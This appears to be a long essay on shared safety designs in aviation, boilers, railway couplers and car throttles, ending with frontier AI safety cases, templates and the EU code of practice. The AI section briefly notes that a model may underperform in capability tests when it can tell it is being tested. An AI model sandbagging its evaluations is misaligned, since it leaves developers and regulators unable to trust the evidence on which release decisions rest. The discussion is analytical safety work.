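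The Boeing 777, which entered service in 1995, has three main flight computers, which Boeing calls channels. Each channel has three lanes, each with a different make of processor. One lane issues the channel's commands while the others check it. If a lane fails, the remaining two keep working, and if a second fails, the channel shuts down. The computers do not drive the actuators directly. According to FlightGlobal, four separate, mainly analogue units convert the pilots' movements into digital signals, and losing one has the same effect as losing a hydraulic system. These units can also bypass the main computers and connect the pilots' controls to the surfaces more directly.

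Boeing originally planned even more dissimilarity. Lala and Harper report that the initial concept had 12 processors in three groups of four, with software in three programming languages. Boeing and its supplier, GEC Avionics, reduced this to nine processors and one language, Ada, but still considered using three compilers to translate the program for the three kinds of processor.

| | Airbus A320 | Boeing 777 |
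|---|---|---|
| Main arrangement | Five computers of two types | Three computers of one type |
| Inside each computer | A command half and a monitor half | Three lanes with different processors |
| After a disagreement | The computer switches off and another takes over | The faulty lane drops out and the others continue |
| Software | Different programs in the two halves | One program in one language |

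The differences extend to the cockpit. Airbus's normal control laws, the rules that translate a pilot's movements into movements of the aircraft, prevent the pilot from exceeding certain limits, whereas Boeing's let the pilot exceed them by using more force. A 2017 paper on flight control architectures still describes the manufacturers as following different philosophies.

Airbus and Boeing share a safety concept but not a reference architecture. In a safety case, both would claim that no single fault can cause a catastrophe, that a fault in one unit cannot spread, and that dissimilar parts protect against shared mistakes. They would need different arguments to support those claims. A proof that the A320's command and monitor halves catch each other's errors is of little use for Boeing's design, in which a channel outvotes a faulty lane. The A320's two halves also have a much easier job than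 the similar-looking doer and checker proposed for cars, because engineers can specify the right answer precisely enough for both halves to calculate it.

### What pushed the makers together

The common failure target was probably the main reason aircraft makers came to similar designs. In the early 1970s, before SIFT and FTMP existed, three American manufacturers fitted their new wide-body jets with computers that could land them in zero visibility. The landing took only a few minutes, but a failure in the last 15 seconds or so could be fatal. Lala and Harper report that Boeing gave the 747 three analogue computers, Lockheed gave the L-1011 two self-checking pairs of digital ones, and Douglas gave the DC-10 two channels with paired analogue computers for each direction of control. All three makers chose redundancy because they could hardly have met the requirement without it, but each was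 free to choose its form.

Public research then gave designers a better understanding of what redundancy could do. NASA also took some of the early risk by flying a converted F-8 fighter 42 times between 1971 and 1973 with an Apollo spacecraft's computer as its main flight control and no mechanical back-up. Lala and his co-authors believe that SIFT and FTMP still shape today's systems. But Lala helped design FTMP, so he may overstate its influence, and Airbus's paired computers come from a line of European designs that goes back to Concorde. The research seems to have influenced the theory of fault tolerance more than the layout of any particular airliner.

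Suppliers carried some of the knowledge between projects. Collins built the L-1011's landing computers, then used the same processor and programming language for FTMP. Competing aircraft makers also accepted a shared method of assurance, although they did not share a flight computer. Traverse (2003) lists the standards to which Airbus developed its computers, including DO-178B for software. Committees of manufacturers, suppliers and regulators wrote DO-178B together. It specifies the evidence a developer must produce but does not prescribe the software's design.

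Published accident investigations spread lessons that a company might have preferred to keep quiet. In June 2020, all three primary flight computers of a China Airlines Airbus A330 shut down as it landed in Taipei. The aircraft lost its automatic brakes, ground spoilers and reverse thrust, and the pilots stopped it about ten metres from the end of the runway. *A real-world Byzantine failure*, a post on the System Safety mailing list, reports the official Taiwanese finding that the computers' command and monitor halves were not synchronised closely enough, so they read different input values and disagreed. The author recognised the old problem from SIFT. Because the investigation report is public, any manufacturer that uses paired computers can check its own for the same weakness.

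American makers had also shared patents since 1917. The Wright and Curtiss companies held the most important ones and had spent years in litigation. When the United States entered the First World War, the government pressed manufacturers to form the Manufacturers Aircraft Association, whose members could use one another's patents. Members paid $200 for each aircraft, and most of the money went to Wright-Martin and Curtiss. They generally licensed their later inventions to one another without charge, though arbitrators could award payment for an exceptional one.

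The US attorney general advised in 1917 that the pool was lawful. In 1972 the Justice Department sued to end it, alleging that it reduced competition in research and development, and a consent decree dissolved it in 1975. As with the carmakers' smog patents, the concern was that sharing weakened the incentive to invent. American aircraft improved enormously during the pool's 58 years, but nobody knows how fast they would have improved without it. Military orders paid for much of the research behind those improvements, which may have made up for any weaker incentive.

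The patent pool probably made it easier for American makers to copy one another's airframes in the 1930s. But European makers outside the pool also built metal monoplanes with retractable landing gear, so the pool was not essential for designs to become similar. It also cannot explain why Airbus and Boeing adopted similar principles for flight computers, because Airbus never belonged to it and it had closed long before the A320 or the 777 flew. Historians also dispute why the pool began. Ron Katznelson and John Howells argue that patents had not blocked aircraft production and that the government, as the main buyer, wanted to pay inventors less.

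### The case for treating cars like aircraft

Lala, Landwehr and Meyer want makers of automated vehicles to learn from this history. They object above all to the common promise that driverless cars will be at least as safe as human drivers. At that level of safety, driverless cars would kill about 36,500 people a year in the United States, or 100 a day. Even cars 100 times safer would kill 365 a year. They would like society to set a numerical target for automated driving, as the FAA did for flight controls. They complain that the car industry's standards instead prescribe processes and let firms certify themselves.

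An airliner has to keep flying for hours after a fault, but a car only has to reach the side of the road, so it does not need nine processors. The landing computers of the 1970s are a better model for cars than full fly-by-wire, because they too had to keep working for only a few minutes after a fault.

How bad their death toll seems depends on what it is compared with. Human drivers already kill about as many people, so cars that were ten times safer would save more than 30,000 lives a year, and more people would die each year spent waiting for a thousandfold improvement. Lala, one of the three, had already called this argument simplistic in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2019), because it is hard to justify sacrificing innocent people for the benefit of others. That is a reasonable objection to a careless launch, but it does not show that the extra road deaths caused by waiting are more acceptable.

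Aviation's target of one in a billion hours applies to a particular failure of the aircraft's equipment, while the total of 36,500 includes every fatal misjudgement on the road. A car could mistake a child for a bag even if all its computers were working perfectly. Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year, or 80 billion hours at 40 miles an hour, so if automated cars made one fatal error in a billion hours, there would be around 80 such accidents a year.

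Differences between the industries limit how closely automated driving can follow aviation's history. Only two companies now make most of the world's large airliners, so regulators can study each design in depth and a few specialists can follow the whole field. Many more firms are developing automated driving, and they use different sensors and software. Airlines also employ trained pilots, who practise emergencies in simulators and can take over when automation disengages. Lala and colleagues recognise that drivers have no such training, so they suggest skipping systems that rely on a distracted driver to intervene at short notice.

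Regulators also have more power over aircraft than over cars. An airliner cannot carry passengers until a regulator has certified it, whereas American carmakers certify their own vehicles. A common target is much less likely to lead firms to similar designs if nobody checks whether they have met it.

The environment may be the greatest obstacle. A flight computer works mainly with quantities such as airspeed, altitude and control angles, and engineers can write equations for how the aircraft should respond. A driverless car has to recognise a cyclist half hidden by a van and guess what she will do next. In a 2019 interview that Lala quotes, Kelly Ortberg, then head of Collins Aerospace and head of Boeing since 2024, said that safety certification requires engineers to determine in advance what a machine will do, and that AI did not allow this. He expected an aircraft using AI to still need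 an overarching system to decide what happened after a failure. This resembles the monitored design that engineers propose for cars, so the safety concept may transfer even though aviation's method of proving it does not.

### One sensor on the 737 MAX

The makers' shared principles did not protect passengers on the Boeing 737 MAX. The aircraft had larger engines than earlier 737s, and these tended to push its nose up further when it was already climbing steeply. To make it handle like its predecessor and spare pilots extra training, Boeing added a program called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System). Lala, drawing on press reports, describes how it worked:

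1. A small vane on each side of the nose measured the angle between the aircraft and the oncoming air.
2. MCAS used only one of the two vanes on any flight, alternating between them from one flight to the next.
3. If the reading reached a threshold, MCAS tilted the horizontal tail to push the nose down, by 0.27 degrees a second for 9.3 seconds, or about 2.5 degrees in all.
4. If the reading stayed high, it could do so again five seconds after the pilots had corrected the tail.

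A faulty vane could therefore make MCAS push the nose down repeatedly. This happened on Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018 and on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, and 346 people died in the two crashes. A cockpit light was supposed to warn pilots when the vanes gave different readings, but on most aircraft it did not work. According to American lawmakers, Boeing had known about the defect since 2017 and planned to fix it in 2020.

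Boeing had known how to protect a computer from a bad sensor since it built the 777 more than 20 years earlier. But the allowed failure rate depends on how serious engineers judge the failure to be. Boeing classified an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major" rather than catastrophic because it assumed that pilots would quickly recognise the problem and switch off the motor that moves the tail. The rules allow a major failure once in 100,000 hours, 10,000 times as often as a catastrophic one, so a design that relied on a single vane could pass. The Ethiopian crew did switch off the motor, but at high speed they could not turn the tail back by hand.

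Bloomfield and Rushby consider MCAS an egregious example of a general pattern. They find no accident of a modern aircraft that resulted from a failure to build the software to its specification, and trace the failures to mistakes in deciding what the system had to do and which hazards it had to handle. MCAS met its specification, and running it on nine dissimilar processors would have produced the same error because all nine would have used data from the same faulty vane.

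A common argument template might have listed the failure of a single sensor as a hazard. That would have helped only if a sceptical reviewer had also challenged the assumption about the pilots, but the FAA had delegated much of its safety assessment to Boeing's own staff. After the crashes, Boeing changed MCAS to compare readings from both vanes, stopped it from repeating its command after the pilots countered it, and limited its power so that they could always overcome it with the control column.

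## Designs made common by codes and by agreement among rivals

In three industries, people set out to make designs alike, unlike Boeing and Airbus, which never negotiated a common flight computer. American engineers wrote a code for steam boilers, and most states made it law. American railways chose one type of coupler for joining their cars, and Congress then set a deadline for fitting automatic couplers. German carmakers wrote a shared method for checking their engine-control computers, and this is the car industry's closest precedent for a common safety case.

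### Steam boilers

A boiler explodes when its shell splits while the water inside is far above its normal boiling point. The pressure drops, and part of the water instantly turns to steam, which takes up more than a thousand times the space the water did. American factories increased the danger by running boilers at higher pressures. ASME's *The True Harnessing of Steam* puts typical pressure at 30 pounds per square inch in 1850 and 80 in 1890, and counts more than 2,000 explosions in the ten years after the society's founding in 1880. Congress had regulated steamboat boilers since 1838, but no state had a legal code for boilers before 1905, according to ASME's *Engineering History*. Factory owners relied largely on insurance companies, whose inspectors looked for cracks and corrosion.

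In March 1905 an old boiler exploded at the Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killing 58 people and injuring 117. J. F. Ahern's *History of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers Boiler and Pressure Vessel* (2015) quotes C. E. Roberts, a manager at the insurer Hartford Steam Boiler, who found no sign of carelessness and blamed "a defect that was impossible to discover". If he was right, a better inspector would not have helped, and manufacturers had to build boilers differently. Engineers already worried about the lap seam, where one edge of the plate overlaps the other. The overlap keeps the shell from being perfectly round, so the plate bends a little whenever the pressure changes, and a hidden crack can grow between the two layers.

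Manufacturers objected to a state law as "needless government interference", but J. F. Ahern reports that ASME helped overcome their objections, and Massachusetts passed its act in 1907. The state's Board of Boiler Rules had five members, including representatives of boiler makers, users, insurers and operators. Its first rules filled only three pages. They included a 25 psi limit for cast-iron boilers and requirements for rivets and for the plugs that melt if the water runs low.

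The manufacturers soon had a different complaint, that boiler rules varied from place to place. Ohio adopted rules in 1911, and other states and cities were writing their own, so a boiler that was legal in one state might be illegal in the next, even though it was no more dangerous there. Manufacturers now preferred one national set of rules to many local ones. Edward Meier, who ran a boiler company, became ASME's president in 1911 and appointed a committee under the engineer John Stevens to write rules that every state could adopt. Manufacturers and users argued over the drafts at hearings in 1914. According to ASME, the first edition of the code, dated 1914 but published in 1915, was a single 114-page book.

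Much of the code consisted of design rules that a manufacturer could apply with a pencil. For a cylindrical shell, the highest permitted pressure was

P = S × t × E / (R × F),

where S is the strength of the steel, t the thickness of the plate, E the strength of the seam as a fraction of the plate's, R the radius of the shell and F a safety factor, normally 5. Take a shell with a radius of 30 inches, made of three-eighths-inch plate that breaks at 55,000 psi. If the seam is 70 per cent as strong as the plate, the boiler may run at about 96 psi. With a seam 90 per cent as strong, it may run at about 124. The code also banned the lap seam on shells more than 36 inches across. Their makers had to butt the edges together and rivet straps over the joint, which keeps the shell round.

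This is closer to a rulebook than to a safety case, because a manufacturer had to follow the formula but did not have to argue that its boiler was safe. But the formula applied to tall and squat boilers alike, and manufacturers went on competing over fuel consumption, size and price. ASME could not compel anyone to use the code, which became binding as states adopted it over several decades. By then, a letter interpreting one paragraph could ruin a company, as happened to Hydrolevel.

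Boiler explosions became much rarer in the decades after 1915, even though pressures continued to rise. Invention & Technology credits the code with having "contributed significantly to public safety". That is plausible, but other things also changed. Steel improved, welding replaced rivets, and insurers kept inspecting boilers. Factories also switched to electric motors powered by distant generating stations, so they had fewer boilers. If explosions fall from 1,000 a year to 200 while the number of boilers halves, for instance, the risk per boiler falls by 60 per cent, not 80, and the code would account for only part of that. Comparing states that adopted the code early with states that adopted it late would provide much better evidence than the national total.

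### Railway couplers

Railway workers originally joined freight cars by hand. A man stood between the cars as one rolled towards the other, guided an iron link into a pocket on the approaching car, and dropped a pin through it. If he was slow, the cars could crush his hand or chest. ASME reports that coupler accidents killed 300 people and injured more than 6,700 in 1888. The links and pins were not standardized, and they often went missing or broke under strain.

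By the 1870s, inventors were offering the railways hundreds of patented replacement couplers. ASME suggests that having so many choices may have delayed a solution, because a sensible manager would rather wait for a clear winner than make an expensive mistake. Cars travelled over many companies' lines, and a railway that chose the wrong coupler would own thousands of cars that could not be coupled to its neighbours'. Waiting also cost the railways little, since courts usually held that an injured worker had accepted the risks of the job.

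Some states moved to require safety couplers before the railways had chosen a design. Scientific American's *Car Builders Perplexed About Car Couplers* reports that New York was about to require an approved safety coupler on all new cars, and that Massachusetts and Michigan already had similar laws. The Master Car Builders' Association, whose members were in charge of the railways' rolling stock, thought the railways would gladly comply if somebody found a coupler that worked well enough in practice. Until then it favoured a "waiting policy". Waiting was reasonable, because two railways could each obey the law with couplers that did not fit together.

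After testing rival designs, the association recommended Eli Janney's coupler in 1887 and made it standard in 1888. The two halves of a Janney coupler resemble curled hands. When the cars meet, the "fingers" swing shut around each other and lock, and a worker can release them with a lever at the side of the car.

This choice could have given Janney control of the market. By the usual account, the owners of his patent waived their rights to the contour, the outline of the faces that must fit together. They gave up less than it seems, since American patents then lasted 17 years and Janney's main one, granted in 1873, was due to expire in 1890. Companies could still invent new mechanisms behind the contour and sue over them. In *St. Louis Car-Coupler Co. v. National Malleable Castings Co.*, decided by the Circuit Court for the Northern District of Ohio in 1897, one company sued another over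 a patent although both made couplers of the "Janney, or M. C. B., type". The court held that if the patent covered anything new, it covered only the exact form in the drawings, so a rival could avoid it by changing the parts. Makers could therefore offer different locks and castings at different prices, as long as their couplers fitted everyone else's and passed the association's tests.

Adopting a standard did not ensure that railroads would use it on their cars. The Pennsylvania Railroad was proud of setting its own standards at its Altoona workshops, and its witness seemed unwilling to compromise on a national design or commit to a timetable. By 1890 the company had apparently converted only about a tenth of its cars.

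Slow conversion was dangerous in itself. If a fraction f of all cars has the new coupler and cars mix at random, only f² of the couplings are automatic. With a tenth of the cars converted, that is one in 100, while another 18 in 100 join a new coupler to an old one. A worker still had to make these mixed couplings by hand, with a link and pin that fitted a slot in the Janney coupler, and railwaymen considered them especially hazardous. Suppose a mixed coupling is one and a half times as dangerous as an old one, and an automatic coupling is perfectly safe. If the original danger is 1, the danger during the conversion is

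(1 − f)² + 1.5 × 2f(1 − f) = 1 + f − 2f².

It rises to about 1.13 when a quarter of the cars have the new coupler, returns to 1 only when half do, and falls to 0.28 when nine-tenths do. The factor of one and a half is invented, but whatever the true figure, a deadline saves lives even if every railway intends to convert eventually.

Lorenzo Coffin, a former railroad commissioner in Iowa, campaigned for such a deadline, and President Benjamin Harrison told Congress that railway workers faced as much danger as soldiers in wartime. The Safety Appliance Act followed in March 1893. According to ASME's *#267 Janney Coupler*, the act required cars that could couple and uncouple without a worker's manual help. It did not name a design, although Vantuono writes in *Mechanical focus* that it mandated the Janney coupler. The act also prevented railways from arguing that a worker had accepted the risk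 of an illegal coupler. The first deadline was January 1898, but the railways obtained extensions until August 1900.

A railway might still have tried to comply by using an automatic coupler that didn't fit other railways' couplers. In 1900 a brakeman named Johnson lost a hand while joining an engine with a Janney coupler to a dining car with a different automatic type. Each would have coupled automatically with its own kind, but not with the other. In *Johnson v. Southern Pacific* (1904), the US Supreme Court held that the act required couplers that worked together. Congress had specified only what couplers had to do, but once most cars had the Janney contour, any new coupler had to match it.

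Federal statistics record more than 400 deaths and about 11,000 injuries from coupling in the year to June 1893, and roughly 200 deaths and fewer than 3,000 injuries in the year to June 1901. The number of railway workers meanwhile grew from about 870,000 to more than a million, so the death rate from coupling fell by around 60 per cent. A general improvement in working conditions cannot explain this fall, because accidents of all kinds killed about 2,700 railway workers in each of the two years, so deaths from other causes rose slightly. The coupler's safety record is therefore much more convincing than the boiler code's.

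The railways later extended the standard from the contour to the whole coupler. Repair yards had been stocking spare parts for many brands, and in 1916 the industry adopted a single design, the Type D. Vantuono traces the contour now in use to the association's 1888 design. Keeping a design for that long could be called lock-in, but failing to agree on one is also dangerous. European railways never agreed on an automatic coupler for ordinary freight wagons, and in most of Europe a worker still climbs between the wagons to join them with a hook and a screw.

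### The three levels of E-Gas

In older cars, a steel cable joins the accelerator pedal to the throttle, a flap that lets air into the engine. An electronic throttle, or "E-Gas" in German, replaces the cable with sensors on the pedal, a computer, and a motor that turns the flap. The computer can continuously coordinate air, fuel and ignition, which saves fuel and reduces emissions. But a faulty computer might open the throttle when nobody is pressing the pedal, which rarely happens with a cable.

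German carmakers dealt with this danger by dividing the engine computer's work into three levels. nvdungx, in *EGAS Architecture Concept*, an engineer's summary of their document, describes them:

- **Level 1** runs the engine. It reads the pedal, works out how much torque (turning force) the driver wants, and controls the throttle, fuel and ignition. It also looks for faults in the sensors and actuators.
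- **Level 2** monitors level 1. It compares what the engine is doing with what the driver asked for, and intervenes if they do not match.
- **Level 3** monitors the processor that runs the other two levels. A separate chip sets the processor test questions and can shut the engine down by itself if the answers are wrong.

Suppose a driver in second gear presses the pedal lightly, asking for 60 newton metres of torque. A corrupted number in the computer's memory makes level 1 calculate 200 instead, and the throttle opens wide.

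1. Level 2 reads the pedal and works out separately that 60 newton metres is reasonable. It adds a margin of 30, so the limit is 90.
2. From the flow of air and the engine's speed, it estimates that the engine is producing 200.
3. It records an "assumed defect" and starts a timer, because a brief mismatch may be only electrical noise.
4. After half a second the engine is still over the limit, so the defect is "confirmed". Level 2 cuts the power to the throttle motor, and a spring returns the flap almost to its closed position.
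5. The driver, warned by a light, still has enough power to crawl to the side of the road.

The half-second matters because the car is accelerating all the while. If the gears multiply the torque by eight, the wheels have a radius of 0.3 metres and the car weighs 1,500 kilograms, the extra 140 newton metres accelerates it by an additional 2.5 metres per second squared. Half a second of this adds about 4.5 km/h to its speed and 30 centimetres to the distance it covers. That is alarming, but most drivers could control it. A shorter delay or a smaller margin would limit the surge further, at the cost of more cars losing power for no good reason. (All the figures are for illustration.)

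Level 3 needs its own chip because levels 1 and 2 both run on the processor, so level 2 is useless if the processor can no longer do arithmetic. The chip might send the processor a pedal position and a torque to test the level 2 calculation, for which only one answer is right. If the processor answers wrongly or too late several times, the chip switches off the throttle and fuel supply without relying on the processor. The computer also tests the switches that do this every time someone drives the car, because a fault in them could otherwise go unnoticed until they were needed.

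Aircraft makers would have installed several computers, but nvdungx points out that the E-Gas design achieves high safety without duplicating the main processor, and so costs less. This works because an engine, unlike a flight computer, can be allowed to stop working. If a floor mat traps the pedal, however, the sensors register a demand for full power, and all three levels treat it as a genuine request from the driver.

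### Who wrote E-Gas and what they kept private

*E-gas Monitoring Concept*, an engineer's blog post (Whiteberry, 2019), names the carmakers in the working group as Audi, BMW, Daimler, Porsche and Volkswagen. They compared their monitoring systems, found them almost the same, and agreed on a standard that other carmakers and suppliers could also use without legal or patent worries. Another blogger, nvdungx, says the group belonged to the VDA, the German car industry's association. Two blog posts are only modest evidence of what the firms intended. Their systems were probably already similar because Bosch supplied engine computers to much of the industry and had applied for a patent on a layered monitoring scheme in the mid-1990s. *Efficient Application of Multi-Core Processors Within the 3-Level Monitoring Concept* (Großmann, Hirz and Fabian, 2016) also dates the concept's introduction to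 the 1990s.

The group's document is freely available on the web and contains 17 guidelines, from the general (protecting life comes first) to the technical (a control unit that requests torque from the engine is responsible for the accuracy of that request). The last guideline requires firms to implement the concept in accordance with ISO 26262, which appeared in 2011. Carmakers had already used three-level monitoring for more than a decade by then, and the group later revised its document to fit the standard. A summary by the Korean blogger 플라잉 준, *E GAS Monitoring Concept의 ISO 26262 Part 3 Concept Part 까지 정리*, shows that the document closely follows the standard's concept phase by defining the system, analysing its hazards and setting safety goals.

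E-Gas therefore includes a shared safety concept, a reference architecture and the upper part of a safety argument, but not the evidence for it. Each carmaker has to show that its own level 2 catches dangerous torque in its own engine, with its own margins and delays. The firms could keep their software, test results and engine models to themselves. The engine models are probably the most valuable, because a firm that can predict torque accurately from air flow has learned a good deal about making an engine efficient.

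They also continued to file patents. *Safety concept in electronic throttle control of internal combustion engine controllers* (Gruenter, 2011) describes a method that calculates the highest acceptable torque from the driver's request, and the actual torque from engine measurements. The patent belongs to Porsche, one of the five carmakers. The promise that anyone could use the published concept evidently did not cover every improvement to it.

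No competition authority seems to have objected to E-Gas. The lack of objection is more informative than it would be for most agreements, because the European Commission later examined the same five carmakers closely for colluding over AdBlue tanks. When it opened its formal investigation in 2018, the Commission said it had insufficient indications that their talks on other technical matters, such as common quality requirements and testing procedures for car parts, broke competition rules. It did not mention E-Gas, so this does not amount to approval. But a carmaker that follows E-Gas can still build a more powerful or cleaner engine than its rivals and add a better monitor, whereas the AdBlue agreement existed to stop anyone from doing better. E-Gas is also public and voluntary, two of the features that usually protect a standard from competition objections.

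The number of accidents E-Gas has prevented is much harder to estimate. Carmakers do not publish how often level 2 intervenes, and unintended acceleration has several causes, including drivers pressing the wrong pedal. The best-known dispute concerned Toyota, which was not in the group. In 2011, NASA engineers reported finding no electronic fault that could explain the dangerous cases they studied. Two years later, an expert witness told an Oklahoma jury that one software task in a Toyota Camry both controlled the throttle and ran several of its safeguards, so a single failure could disable them together. The jury found Toyota liable for a fatal crash and awarded $3 million. Separating levels 1 and 2 is meant to avoid the danger the witness described, but the verdict does not prove that a faulty task caused the crash, let alone that E-Gas would have prevented it.

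Engineers have also applied the concept to electric cars. *Functional Safety for Hybrid and Electric Vehicles* treats torque monitoring in petrol and diesel engines as well established and adapts it to an electric drive. nvdungx used the three levels for a converter that supplies a car's low-voltage battery, where the hazard is overheating. nvdungx also warns that the concept suits systems of low or moderate criticality that can simply shut down, and that automated driving needs systems that keep working after a fault. When E-Gas cuts the engine, a person is still steering, but a driverless car on a motorway would need the fallback that TTTech's forum included in its designs.

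### Code, statute and consortium compared

| | Boiler code | Janney coupler | E-Gas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared part | Construction rules and pressure limits | The contour, and later the whole coupler | A safety concept in three levels |
| Authors | A committee of an engineering society | The railways' own car builders | Five carmakers |
| Role of the law | Massachusetts acted first, and other states later adopted ASME's code | Congress set a deadline five years after the railways chose a design | No law required it |
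| Time taken | Ten years from the Grover disaster to the code | 27 years from Janney's patent to the final deadline | Roughly a decade from first use to a published standard |
| What firms still competed on | Type of boiler, fuel consumption and price | Locks, castings and price | Engines, software and calibration |
| Evidence of greater safety | Fewer explosions, with many possible causes | A sharp fall in coupling deaths alone | No published measurements |

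The firms joined for different reasons. The Janney coupler became more useful to a railway as more of its neighbours adopted it, because their cars had to fit together. Boilers do not have to fit together, but their makers came to support a national code because conflicting state rules made it expensive to sell the same boiler everywhere. Carmakers had neither reason, since one car's throttle does not have to work with another's. But by sharing a design, they could save on engineering, buy similar parts from the same suppliers, and tell a court after an accident that they had followed the industry's accepted method. Makers of driverless shuttles are in much the same position as the carmakers.

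Law was most useful where the people who paid for safety were not the people in danger. Railways had to pay for couplers, but it was their workers who lost fingers, and even a standard that the industry had chosen spread slowly until Congress intervened. Manufacturers resisted the first boiler law for a similar reason. Carmakers needed less legal pressure to adopt E-Gas because a car that speeds up by itself frightens the customer who bought it. The American rules on accelerators dated from when cables worked the throttle. They required the throttle to return to idle within a second or so if any one part came loose, which is easy to check on a cable but hard to interpret for a computer. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Accelerator Control Systems* (2012), a proposal by the federal road-safety agency, set out to cover the failures of electronic throttles more fully, well over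 a decade after carmakers had begun to use three-level monitoring.

In all three cases, the people who wrote the shared designs had years of experience with the technology. Engineers had been studying burst boilers for most of a century, the car builders could test couplers that already existed, and the five carmakers mostly wrote down what they were doing anyway. The developers of automated cars cannot yet count on such experience. But people also die while an industry waits to gain it. Going by the federal figures, the Janney coupler saved about 200 workers a year once nearly every car had it, so each five years of delay meant about a thousand more deaths.

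## Common safety cases for frontier AI

Frontier AI developers understand their systems much less well than the engineers who wrote the boiler code and E-Gas understood theirs. By the start of December 2026, the developers had no common safety case. Researchers had published argument templates, a European code of practice asked large developers for much the same report, and OpenAI had begun writing safety cases for its own training runs. In Washington, though, most attention went to a proposal that developers slow down together. Competition law treats that kind of agreement far more harshly than a shared template.

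### The argument that a model cannot do the harm

Developers have converged most in their safety frameworks, the company-wide plans that set out which dangers they test for and what they do if they find them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation organisation METR, compared three early frameworks. In all three, the developers set conditions for halting development, called for tests that bring out a model's full abilities, and said they intended to explore outside or board oversight.

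Buhl and colleagues explain that a safety case concerns a single system and must also justify the framework, by showing why a model below the company's danger thresholds is safe enough to release. According to *All the lab's AI safety plans*, Anthropic's 2025 plans included an "affirmative case" that the company had reduced the most pressing risks from models with misaligned goals to an acceptable level.

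In 2024 Joshua Clymer and colleagues sorted the arguments for an AI model's safety into four kinds. A developer can argue that its model cannot cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would stop it, that it is trustworthy enough not to try, or that a credible AI adviser has judged it safe. Researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute then wrote templates and sketches for particular safety cases, including one for a model that cannot carry out dangerous cyberattacks.

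The inability argument is the simplest. Buhl and colleagues sketch one for an assistant that anyone with a free account can use. Its objective is to keep the yearly chance of causing an event that kills 1,000 or more people below one in ten million. With a virus as the example, the argument runs like this:

1. The developer lists the ways the model could contribute to such an event. One is that it helps an amateur make a dangerous virus.
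2. It consults experts and sets a red line for each, meaning an ability without which the harm could not happen. Here that might be the ability to guide an amateur through the laboratory steps at which amateurs usually fail.
3. It chooses test tasks that any model past the red line could do, such as working out why a cell culture died.
4. It tests the model on them, with the tools and prompts that a determined user would try, and has outsiders test it too.
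5. It adds a buffer for improvements after release. The sketch allows for a year of better prompting and supporting software, and for further training with over a tenth of the original computing.
6. If the model stays below every red line by that margin, the developer concludes that it cannot cause the harm. Once improvements have used up the buffer, the developer needs a new safety case.

Buhl and colleagues offer this as an illustration and do not claim that such a case would be sound. It depends mainly on the second and third steps, because test results alone cannot support so strict an objective. If a model fails all of 200 independent attempts at a task, its true success rate could still be as high as about 3/200, or 1.5 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. At that rate, 150 of 10,000 malicious attempts a year might succeed. The developer therefore has to show that the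 model also fails at much easier tasks, or that the task is only one of several obstacles.

The argument also assumes that the model performs as well as it can in tests, which it may not do if it can tell that it is being tested. And the argument no longer applies once a model has the ability in question, so the developer has to argue from safeguards instead. Buhl and colleagues foresaw this in 2024 and admitted that nobody yet knew how to assure the safety of such models reliably. In August 2026 OpenAI reported preliminary findings that its Astra model could reach the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity, according to EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate*.

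### Criticism of the templates

Two developers can fill in the same template but mean different things by the same terms. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) observe that one team's "robustness claim" may differ substantially from another's, so nobody can compare them. They propose common categories for claims, arguments and evidence, and four reusable patterns for problems that are especially difficult with AI.

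In one pattern, used when there is no agreed right answer to test against, the developer argues that the system is no worse than what it replaces. Suppose a government buys software to score bids for contracts. Nobody can prove that a score is correct, but the developer may be able to show that the software disagrees with human assessors no more often than they disagree with one another. Lee and colleagues warn that the existing system was often never certified itself, so matching it may prove little. They tried their approach on a tender-evaluation system like this, which has far fewer uses than a frontier model with millions of users.

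Feakins and colleagues have a more basic complaint, that developers mostly start AI safety cases once the model is finished. An aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and tests such as firing birds into it are only part of the safety argument. An AI developer could similarly decide before training to leave out data about pathogens, or reject a design that would hide the model's reasoning. A developer that starts its safety case just before release can report only that it looked for problems and found none.

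They also find faults in the arguments themselves. In one template, the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack rests directly on test results, with no explanation of why those tests should rule out an attack that nobody has thought of.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, doubts that safety cases are useful at all, because he thinks writing them makes people reason worse. He would rather developers concentrated on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case does collect evidence about risks, from the start of development. That is a fair answer for a case begun early, but a team that writes one the week before a launch has a strong incentive to conclude that the model is safe. If all developers used a common template, they would share its faults, although critics would have only one document to correct.

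### The European code of practice

European regulators have done more than developers to make safety reports alike. In July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice that helps developers of general-purpose models show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code's chapter on safety and security asks developers of the most capable models to send the EU's AI Office a report on each one.

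In this report the developer describes the model, explains how it assessed and reduced the risks, and includes any reports from outside evaluators. It must also justify its view that the remaining risks are acceptable, and state its safety margins and the conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. These contents cover all four parts of a safety case. But each developer sets its own level of acceptable risk and builds its own argument, so the code standardizes the report's topics more than its argument.

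Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the companies that signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, while xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the code created legal uncertainty, went far beyond the AI Act and would hold back AI development in Europe. Google signed but warned against slow approvals and requirements that might expose trade secrets. Both companies raised the familiar objections about innovation and earned advantage, and neither based its complaint on competition law.

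American state law has pushed in the same direction. In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how its practices fit both the European code and California's law on frontier AI (OpenAI 2026). The framework uses one process for the "catastrophic" risks in the Californian law and the "systemic" risks in the European code. Boiler makers wanted a national code for much the same reason, so that they could follow one set of rules instead of a different set in each state.

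Rivals learn little from the European reports, since developers publish at most a summary and may remove sensitive commercial information. Before the code existed, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, surveyed 76 specialists about 27 safety measures, including "sharing safety cases". Several feared that companies would abuse an exception for "proprietary information" to avoid full disclosure, and some thought safety cases might become a box-ticking exercise.

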